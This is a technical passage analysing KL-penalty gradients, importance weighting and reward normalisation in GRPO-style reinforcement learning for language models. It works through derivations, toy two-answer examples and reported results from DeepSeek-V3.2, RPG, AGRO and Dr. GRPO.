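where $A$ is the advantage. The weight multiplies only the reward term. Zhang and colleagues propose $w\,k_3$ as the corrected penalty. According to Liu and colleagues, implementations that put a KL estimate in the loss commonly leave the weight out.

### The two effects of a differentiated weight

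In the reward term $wA$, the weight $w$ corrects the sampling and also supplies the gradient, because the advantage $A$ is a fixed number and only $w$ depends on the parameters. If the software treated $w$ as a constant, the reward would have no effect on training, even on fresh samples.

The same applies to the penalty. Since $\nabla w=w\,\nabla\log\pi$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla(w\,k_3)=w\,\big(k_3\,\nabla\log\pi+\nabla k_3\big)=w\,k_1\,\nabla\log\pi,$$

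where the last step is the cancellation that also occurs when k3 is in both the reward and the loss. Averaged over $\mu$, this is exactly the gradient of the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. On fresh samples every weight equals 1, but its derivative is still $\nabla\log\pi$, so the weight still changes the gradient.

The next table shows the penalty's expected gradient in the two-answer problem when the good answer has probability 0.8 under the current policy and 0.2 under the reference. The correct value is 0.444.

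| Weight on k3 | Fresh samples | Samples from the older policy (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in GRPO | 0.600 | 1.050 |
| Treated as a constant | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Differentiated | 0.444 | 0.444 |

A constant weight corrects the sampling, but the resulting gradient is still that of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Without a weight, the older samples make the pull towards the reference far too strong. They contain twice as many bad answers as fresh samples would, and the gradient of k3 is 16 times as large on a bad answer as on a good one.

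*EMA Policy Gradient* separates the two effects. Its on-policy correction of k3, called k3++, uses the ratio $\pi/\mathrm{sg}(\pi)$, where "sg" (stop-gradient) marks the constant copy. This ratio changes only the direction of the KL. For samples from another policy, the paper also multiplies by a constant weight, $\mathrm{sg}(\pi/\mu)$. The product has the same value and derivative as $\pi/\mu$, so using both factors is equivalent to differentiating the ordinary weight. Separating them lets a designer who wants the forward KL correct the sampling without accidentally changing the direction.

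The same paper's simpler K4, which multiplies the ratio by a constant copy of k1, has the same gradient as k3++ on every sample.

### DeepSeek's revised penalty

*DeepSeek-V3.2* adopted the differentiated weight. It multiplies k3 at each token in GRPO's penalty by $\pi/\mu$, the correction Zhang and colleagues had published in May 2025. DeepSeek had introduced the original penalty, so the change matters for the dispute over whether that penalty was a bug. According to the report, the new gradient is unbiased and helps training converge stably.

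If a sampled token has become much less likely under the policy than under the reference, the unweighted gradient of k3 raises its probability very strongly. Suppose the policy's probability for a token is 0.001, the reference's is 0.1 and the older policy's was 0.002. The unweighted gradient multiplies the token's score function by $1-100=-99$. With the weight, the factor is $0.5\times\log 0.01=-2.3$. If the policy's probability falls further, the original factor grows without limit, while the corrected one shrinks to zero. The change is meant to prevent these large updates. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that they are noisy, and that the noise accumulates and degrades later samples.

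The section that introduces the weight gives this argument for it but no ablation. The change both corrects the sampling and replaces the forward KL with the reverse KL, so better stability could come from either. According to the report, a weak penalty or none at all can work better for mathematics. That leaves less for the correction to improve there.

### Why exact weights are too noisy for long answers

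The revised gradient is unbiased for the KL of each next-token distribution at a given prefix, but the prefixes still come from the older policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction at token $t$ needs the product of the ratios of all tokens up to $t$, whereas GRPO, like PPO, uses only the ratio of token $t$.

The product is exact but can be extremely noisy. For any prefix, a token's ratio averages 1 over samples from $\mu$. If its variance is $v$ at every prefix, the product over $T$ tokens has variance

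$$(1+v)^T-1.$$

For a 1,000-token answer, ratios that typically differ from 1 by 3% ($v=0.001$) give a variance of 1.7. If they typically differ by 10% ($v=0.01$), the variance is about 21,000. By the usual rule of thumb, about 21,000 of these answers are then as informative as one fresh answer. Using single-token ratios avoids this growth but introduces some bias.

This also resolves an apparent disagreement about k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues recommend it for off-policy training because the penalty then gets the same importance weight as the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* says that k1 in the reward is biased off-policy, like the other three configurations it studies. Liu and colleagues are right in the case they consider, where a whole answer is one choice with one weight. With single-token ratios, the penalties on later tokens are averaged over the older policy's continuations,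 so the bias remains.

### Regularised policy gradient

Zhang and colleagues build their method, Regularised Policy Gradient (RPG), around the corrected weights. The policy that generates the samples also serves as the reference, and they periodically replace it with the current policy. For the reverse KL, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[-w\,r+\beta\,(w\log w-w)\big],$$

and its gradient is $-\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,(r-\beta\log w)\,\nabla\log\pi]$. The reward and the penalty therefore have the same weight. A second version holds the factor $w\,(r-\beta\log w)$ constant and differentiates only $\log\pi$, as in REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm. Before clipping, the two versions have the same gradient. Neither needs a separate reference model in memory, because the software can store the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

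RPG clips the weights to limit the noise. In these experiments, it keeps them between 0.8 and 1.28, with a further limit for negative advantages. Because the advantage includes the penalty, the clipping applies to both the reward and the penalty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clipping reintroduces some bias.

Training used 13,900 mathematics problems, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens. The table shows the best percentage accuracy on two years of AIME reached during training, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

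| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 44.0 | 40.6 |
| DAPO | 57.4 | 47.4 |
| RPG, reverse KL | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| RPG, forward KL | 61.8 | 48.7 |
| RPG in REINFORCE style, reverse KL | 57.8 | 52.1 |
| RPG in REINFORCE style, forward KL | 59.6 | 50.3 |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. RPG borrows several techniques from DAPO, such as filtering out problems that are too easy or too hard, so DAPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO. RPG beat DAPO in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. But RPG also clips differently and uses a KL penalty with a moving reference, so the results show that the whole method works well, but not how much the importance weight contributes. Running GRPO with and without the weight on its KL term, with everything else unchanged, would measure that.

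### Mismatch that disappears and mismatch that lasts

If training settles while the sampling policy is only a few updates behind the current policy, the two become equal. All importance weights are then 1, so the sampling error is zero. Reusing batches or generating answers asynchronously therefore changes the path of training and possibly its stability, but not the policies at which it can settle. Omitting the derivative of the weight does change where training can settle. In the two-answer problem with $q=0.2$ and $\beta=0.5$, GRPO with delayed samples can settle at 0.653, the forward-KL optimum, and differentiating the weight moves this to the intended 0.649.

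A difference between the generating and training software persists after the parameters stop changing, and it affects rare answers most. Suppose the training software gives the bad answer probability 0.001 and the generating software produces it with probability 0.002. If the samples are not reweighted, the pull of k3 towards the reference doubles, because nearly all of it comes from the bad answer.

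*DeepSeek-V3.2* takes $\mu$ directly from the generating software, so its weights correct for the difference between the generating and training software as well as for the age of the samples. If a recipe instead recalculated the old probabilities with the training software, the weights would correct only for age.

Some mismatches are too large for importance weights to handle well. DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. The generation and training programs can choose different subnetworks for the same token, so the optimiser may update parameters that were not used to generate it. DeepSeek records the choices made during generation and enforces them during training, which the report describes as crucial for stability.

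Another mismatch comes from top-p sampling, which improves answers by never generating the least likely tokens. Weights can't correct for tokens that are never sampled. If the remaining tokens have 95% of the policy's probability, every weight is 0.95 and the score function no longer averages to zero, so even a constant baseline affects the expected update. DeepSeek stores which tokens were permitted and applies the same restriction to the policy during training.

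### A penalty that needs no weights

With a fixed dataset, the sampling policy stays fixed while the trained policy changes, but this mismatch can be handled without exact weights. Tang and colleagues show that the squared log-ratio penalty (k2 in the loss) can keep the intended optimum with samples from almost any policy. This requires an unweighted reward term and a particular baseline.

Their method, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), starts from a property of the intended optimum $\pi^*$. Define the regularised reward as

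$$R(y)=r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

At $\pi^*$, it has the same value for every answer. AGRO therefore minimises half the variance of $R$ over the available samples. The descent direction is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(R(y)-\bar R_\mu)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

where $\bar R_\mu$ is the average of $R$ over $\mu$. At $\pi^*$ the bracket is zero for every answer, so the update is zero however often each answer appears. The variance is zero at no other policy, provided that $\mu$ can produce every answer that the reference can. If each answer has its own parameter in a softmax, the variance is a convex quadratic function of these parameters, so small exact steps converge from any starting point.

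In code, this is k1 in the reward without an importance weight. The software must recompute the log-ratio at each update and take the group average after subtracting the penalty. The choice of baseline affects the expected update unless the samples are fresh. The following results are for the two-answer problem with $q=0.2$, $\beta=0.5$, no clipping, and all samples from the reference throughout training. The intended probability is 0.649.

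| Reward term | Penalty | Final probability of the good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | k3 in the loss, no weight (GRPO) | 0.584 |
| Weighted | k3 in the loss, constant weight | 0.653 |
| Weighted | k3 in the loss, differentiated weight | 0.649 |
| Unweighted, average reward as baseline | Exact gradient of the reverse KL | 0.474 |
| Unweighted, average reward as baseline | k2 in the loss, no weight | 0.532 |
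| Unweighted, average of $R$ as baseline | k2 in the loss, no weight (AGRO) | 0.649 |

Even the exact gradient of the reverse KL leads to the wrong policy if the reward term is wrong. Tang and colleagues found the same in a small simulated problem, where AGRO converged to $\pi^*$ on fixed data but ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not. Weighting only the reward would also unbalance AGRO, giving 0.627 in this example.

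The guarantee is weaker for a real network that cannot represent $\pi^*$ exactly. The choice of $\mu$ then affects which answers the network fits best, because answers that are common under $\mu$ contribute more to the variance.

Tang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH using only answers from the starting model. Without a penalty, performance collapsed after repeated passes through the data. At $\beta=0.01$, AGRO reached a higher peak than policy gradient with a KL penalty. Part of that gap may arise because the policy gradient method computed its penalty token by token, which leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones. In another test, they replaced fresh samples with stored ones half the time, and the two methods performed about equally. AGRO's advantage may therefore be small when the samples are only moderately old. They warn that AGRO can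 become unstable if the data are too far from the current policy.

### Asynchronous training runs

*A Comedy of Estimators* tests the usual penalties with a lag of up to ten training steps. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a number puzzle, for up to 350 steps. They used a GRPO variant with 16 answers per problem, a batch size of 512, answers of up to 4,096 tokens and $\beta=0.005$.

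| Penalty | Training |
|---|---|
| None | Unstable |
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Unstable |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |

All four penalties have biased gradients in this setting, so bias alone cannot explain which runs failed. The direction in which each penalty pushes the policy on average is a better explanation. When whole answers are sampled from a given $\mu$, an unweighted k3 loss minimises $\sum_y\mu(y)\,k_3(y)$. This sum is never negative and, if $\mu$ can produce every answer, is zero only at the reference. Old samples therefore change how strongly k3 pulls the policy towards the reference, but the minimum stays there. k1 in the loss has no such minimum, and on reused samples it pushes the policy away from the one that generated them. k3 in the reward can drive the probability of rare answers towards zero even on fresh samples.

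The penalty was too weak, as in the Llama runs at $\beta=0.001$, to show which configuration would eventually reach the intended policy. In the final tests of the MATH-trained model, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every task. Part of that gap may arise because the two penalties differ in strength at the same $\beta$, as with fresh samples.

*EMA Policy Gradient*, published in 2026, also reports that a small penalty was necessary to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters. It does not separate the effect of old samples from other possible causes.

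DeepSeek adds a safeguard separate from the KL penalty. It drops the reward term for an answer with a negative advantage if the answer's average log-ratio $\log(\mu/\pi)$ per token exceeds a threshold. These are below-average answers that the current policy has become much less likely to give. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead training. The paper reports that dropping the reward term made some otherwise unstable runs more stable. The KL penalty still applies to these answers, so its importance weight matters most for the samples that are most off-policy.

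## Rewards divided by their spread and by answer length

GRPO's reward term also differs from the gradient of expected reward, even on fresh samples and without a KL penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts and weakens any KL penalty. Dividing by answer length affects the baseline, because its contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero.

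### The arcsine objective

Let rewards be 0 or 1, and let $p$ be the policy's probability of answering a prompt correctly. In a large group, the mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{r(y)-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\big).$$

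*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) independently derived this result. Averaged over prompts, GRPO's reward term follows the gradient of the mean of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the gradient of the mean success rate.

For a single prompt without a penalty, both objectives are highest at $p=1$. They can be highest at different policies when prompts share parameters and the model has to trade success on one prompt against success on another. Suppose one change to the parameters raises a prompt's success rate from 50% to 60%, and another raises a different prompt's from 1% to 5%. The first adds more to the average success rate (10 points against 4), but the second adds more to the arcsine objective (0.25 against 0.20).

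Real groups are smaller, which limits the effect. Davis and Recht also derive the exact weight on $\nabla p$ for a group of $M$ answers. It is the average of

$$\sqrt{\frac{M-s-1}{s+1}}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{M-s}}$$

over $s$, the number of correct answers among the other $M-1$. As $p$ approaches 0 or 1, this weight approaches $\sqrt{M-1}$, whereas the large-group weight goes to infinity. With groups of two it equals 1 for every $p$, so the scaling has no effect on 0/1 rewards. With groups of eight it ranges only from 1.86 to 2.65.

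### Which prompts gain influence

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that GRPO's update for one sampled group is the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average score functions of its correct and incorrect answers. If GRPO didn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, the multiplier would be the variance. Evenly split groups have the largest multiplier either way, but with the division it exceeds that of lopsided groups by a smaller factor.

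They applied the formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. Under the arcsine objective, very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the total gradient, compared with 13.9% without scaling. The shift would be smaller with groups of eight because the weights are flatter. At that size, 44% of groups are all correct or all wrong, and these contribute nothing to the gradient with or without scaling.

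Measurements from a training run support this. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that, among groups of eight answers with mixed results, the factor $1/\sigma$ averaged 2.84 for hard prompts and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. The difference could not have been large, because $1/\sigma$ must lie between 2 and 3.02 in such groups. Hard prompts produced a usable update on 2.14 steps per run and easy ones on 5.26, and this difference matters much more.

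### A weaker penalty and a second rest point

When the KL penalty is in the loss, GRPO divides the reward but not the penalty. With the correct gradient of the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and large groups, the expected update is

$$\frac{\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\sigma}-\beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac1\sigma\Big(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

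where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. The effective penalty strength is $\beta\sigma$. For 0/1 rewards it is half of $\beta$ at $p=0.5$ and a tenth of $\beta$ at $p=0.99$, so the penalty weakens as the policy becomes more consistent.

If the policy can adjust every answer's probability freely, a rest point that gives every answer some probability must satisfy

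$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\beta\sigma)}.$$

This looks like the intended optimum, but $\sigma$ depends on $\pi$, so the equation can have several solutions or none. In the two-answer problem it becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\beta\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right).$$

For $q=0.2$ and $\beta=1$, the intended probability of the good answer is 0.405. With scaling, training has a stable rest point near 0.681 and an unstable one near 0.935. Between them, the penalty is stronger than the reward and pulls $p$ down toward 0.681. Above 0.935, the reward is stronger and pushes $p$ to 1. A run that starts at the reference would normally stop near 0.681, unless noise carries it past 0.935.

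A weaker penalty removes both rest points. At $q=0.2$ this happens once $\beta$ falls below about 0.90, and training then drives the probability to 1 from any starting point, even though the intended probability is lower (0.649 at $\beta=0.5$, for example).

Finite groups soften this result because the reward's weight is capped. The table compares the variants at $q=0.2$ and $\beta=1$.

| Reward term | Penalty | Stable rest points | Unstable |
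|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | Reverse KL (intended) | 0.405 | None |
| Scaled, groups of 8 | Reverse KL | 0.625 | None |
| Scaled, groups of 64 | Reverse KL | 0.675 and 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Scaled, large groups | Reverse KL | 0.681 | 0.935 |
| Unscaled | k3 in the loss | 0.447 | None |
| Scaled, large groups | k3 in the loss | 0.670 | None |

GRPO's k3 penalty avoids the runaway. As $p$ approaches 1, the penalty's pull towards the reference, $\beta(p-q)$, stays large, while the scaled reward's push, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, shrinks to zero. Correcting the penalty's gradient while keeping the reward scaling can therefore remove a restraint that the incorrect gradient provided.

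Another way to avoid the problem is to put k1 in the reward before the division. The algorithm then divides the whole objective's gradient by one positive number, so the update changes direction at the intended probability $p^*$. However, the spread of the penalised rewards shrinks to zero there along with the gradient, so the update doesn't fade near $p^*$. In the two-answer problem with large groups, the update is $+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ below $p^*$ and $-\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ above it, and a fixed step size would make $p$ jump back and forth across $p^*$.

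### Vojnovic and Yun's stationary policies

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out which policies a further round of GRPO training would leave unchanged, ignoring clipping and treating each answer as one choice. They also noticed that the penalty's gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which they call the reverse KL, and found it unclear whether GRPO's designers had intended this.

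With groups of two, the better answer gets an advantage of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, however much their rewards differ. For two answers with fixed rewards, the stationary policy is then exactly the forward-KL optimum with unscaled 0/1 rewards. If the rewards are random, the effective penalty is $\beta$ divided by the better answer's margin, which is its chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing one. An answer that wins 80% of comparisons and loses the rest has a margin of 0.6.

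In the large-group limit, the condition is $\beta(p-q)=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, whose solution is

$$p=\frac{1+2\beta^2q+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}.$$

This gives the 0.670 in the table and is always at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, while the bound for groups of two is $1-\beta$. At $\beta=0.04$ and $q=0.2$, a policy trained with large groups would end up giving the wrong answer about once in 980 samples, compared with once in 32 at the forward-KL optimum that groups of two reach. For groups of 64, the size used in the original experiments, the exact finite-group weight gives about once in 230.

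The formula also does not contain the size of the rewards. If the two answers scored 0.50 and 0.51 instead of 0 and 1, the intended probability at $\beta=1$ would fall from 0.405 to 0.202, barely above the reference, but GRPO would still settle at 0.670. This is a risk with a learned reward model, because small differences between its scores may be mostly error.

Vojnovic and Yun then changed one part of the algorithm at a time. With the intended KL and groups of two, the stationary policy for two answers with fixed 0/1 rewards is the intended optimum. With the intended KL and large groups, they find two rest points between 0 and 1 if $\beta$ is large enough, and none otherwise. They describe both as maxima in the main text, but the derivative in their appendix is negative between the two points and positive above the upper one, so the upper one is unstable.

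Removing the scaling and correcting the KL gives an optimum of the intended form for any group size $M$. If the baseline includes the answer being scored, however, the reward term is multiplied by $(M-1)/M$, while a penalty in the loss is not. The effective penalty coefficient is then $\beta M/(M-1)$, which is twice $\beta$ for groups of two and 14% above $\beta$ for groups of eight.

### Three or more reward levels

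The arcsine objective exists because, with 0/1 rewards, the average reward determines the standard deviation. With partial credit, policies with the same average can have different standard deviations. For example, a policy that always scores 0.5 and one that scores 0 and 1 equally often both average 0.5, but the first has a standard deviation of zero.

For large groups the update is $\nabla\bar r/\sigma$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Let the policy score 1 with probability $a$, 0.5 with probability $b$ and 0 otherwise, and take $a$ and $b$ as the parameters. Then $\bar r=a+b/2$ and the update is $(1/\sigma,\,1/(2\sigma))$. At $a=b=1/3$, its cross-derivatives are

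$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\frac1\sigma=1.84,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\,\frac1{2\sigma}=0.$$

The update fails the symmetry test, so it is not the gradient of any function. This is harmless for a single prompt without a penalty, because the update is a positive multiple of the average reward's gradient. With several prompts, each prompt's gradient has a different multiplier, and the combined update can lower the average reward.

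Small groups can do worse, even on a single prompt. With groups of two, only the ranking of rewards matters. Suppose one approach always scores 0.4, while another scores 1 in 40% of attempts and 0.3 in the rest. The second has the higher average (0.58), but the first wins 60% of comparisons. A policy that can only choose between the two will therefore end up always choosing the first when trained with groups of two. This cannot happen with 0/1 rewards, because an approach's chance of winning a comparison minus its chance of losing equals the difference in success rates.

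### Dividing by answer length

Averaging over an answer's tokens multiplies its score function by $A(y)/|y|$, where $A$ is the advantage and $|y|$ the number of tokens. Leave out the standard deviation for now, and let $b$ be a constant baseline. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{r(y)-b}{|y|}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{r(y)}{|y|}\right]-b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac1{|y|}\right].$$

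The baseline's term no longer averages to zero. It pushes the policy towards longer answers, as k1 in the loss does with the same averaging. The first term favours short correct answers.

With a baseline of 0.5, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a push of $-0.005$ per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets $-0.0005$, so the update discourages long wrong answers less. This bias can favour a less accurate way of answering. Suppose 100-token answers succeed 20% of the time and 1,000-token answers 10%, while other kinds of answer keep the overall average at 50%. The average pushes per token are then $-0.003$ and $-0.0004$. If the two kinds are equally common and the policy can adjust them freely, the longer, less accurate kind becomes more likely relative to the shorter kind.

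GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, which changes with the policy. The update's Jacobian therefore contains products of the derivatives of $p$ and of $\mathbb{E}_\pi[1/|y|]$, which need not be symmetric. Dividing by length can thus make the update non-conservative even with 0/1 rewards.

### The evidence from Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified both divisions as biases and removed them. They called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides every answer's sum over tokens by the same constant, such as the maximum permitted length. Their experiments used no KL penalty.

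The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. Its developers reported that its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of emerging reasoning skills. Liu and colleagues argued that the length bias in the loss could account for part of the growth.

When the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model was trained on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, its answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, but with Dr. GRPO they did not grow in this uncontrolled way. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than GRPO and similar accuracy. Answers also grew less with Dr. GRPO on a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining.

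The results fit the derivation, but the experiment removed both divisions at once, so it cannot show which one lengthened the answers. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) suggests that dividing by the standard deviation may also matter. On the number puzzle Countdown, adding this division made answers grow faster and stay longer, and the training reward stalled. Runs that kept only the negative advantages showed the same pattern, while runs that kept only the positive ones behaved like training without the division.

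*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging. This agrees with the predicted bias, but problem difficulty could also explain it, since harder problems may need longer answers and produce more mistakes. A second method, DRPO, showed the same pattern.

The error of dividing by answer length is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they examined, including TRL, OpenRLHF and VeRL, even though PPO's formula has no such division. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division only rescales the loss.

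DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in a group counts equally. Its divisor still varies between groups, which gives less weight to prompts that get long answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) lists seven methods besides Dr. GRPO that drop length normalisation entirely.

### A bias or a choice of objective

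Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a "difficulty bias". Thrampoulidis and colleagues treat this weighting as a choice of *surrogate reward*, an increasing function $F(p)$ that training maximises in place of $p$. Their recipe for any such function is to multiply each centred reward by $F'(\hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the group's success rate. Choosing $F(p)=p$ gives the unscaled update, and choosing $F(p)=2\arcsin\sqrt p$ gives GRPO's.

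The same recipe can be used in reverse, to find the surrogate that a given update maximises. Multiplying GRPO's update by $1-\hat p$, which gives hard prompts more weight, yields the surrogate $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues read the second term as a regulariser that favours uncertainty, and note that the developers of the Kimi 1.5 model achieved the same weighting by sampling hard problems more often. This surrogate is still highest at $p=1$, but a strong enough entropy bonus moves the maximum below $p=1$, where the policy gives some wrong answers.

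Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine, or any other transformation, to the plain success rate. They compare the dispute to the choice between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task. If the policy can answer every prompt perfectly, all increasing functions of the success rate have the same optimum. They add that the effect of a transformation on a real model with many prompts is hard to predict.

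Experiments have not settled whether the scaling helps. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single parameter, and found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Because the prompts share no parameters, the simulation measures learning speed but cannot show whether gains on hard prompts reduce accuracy on others. Thrampoulidis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Khatri and others in which training without the scaling was competitive with GRPO.

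The surrogate view gives a good reason to accept dividing 0/1 rewards by their spread as a way to weight prompts when there is no KL penalty. This reasoning doesn't apply when the loss includes a penalty, because the choice of $F$ then changes the final policy even for a single prompt, as the move from 0.405 to 0.681 shows. It also doesn't cover partial credit with large groups, where the scaled update isn't the gradient of any objective, or the division by length, which both analyses leave out.
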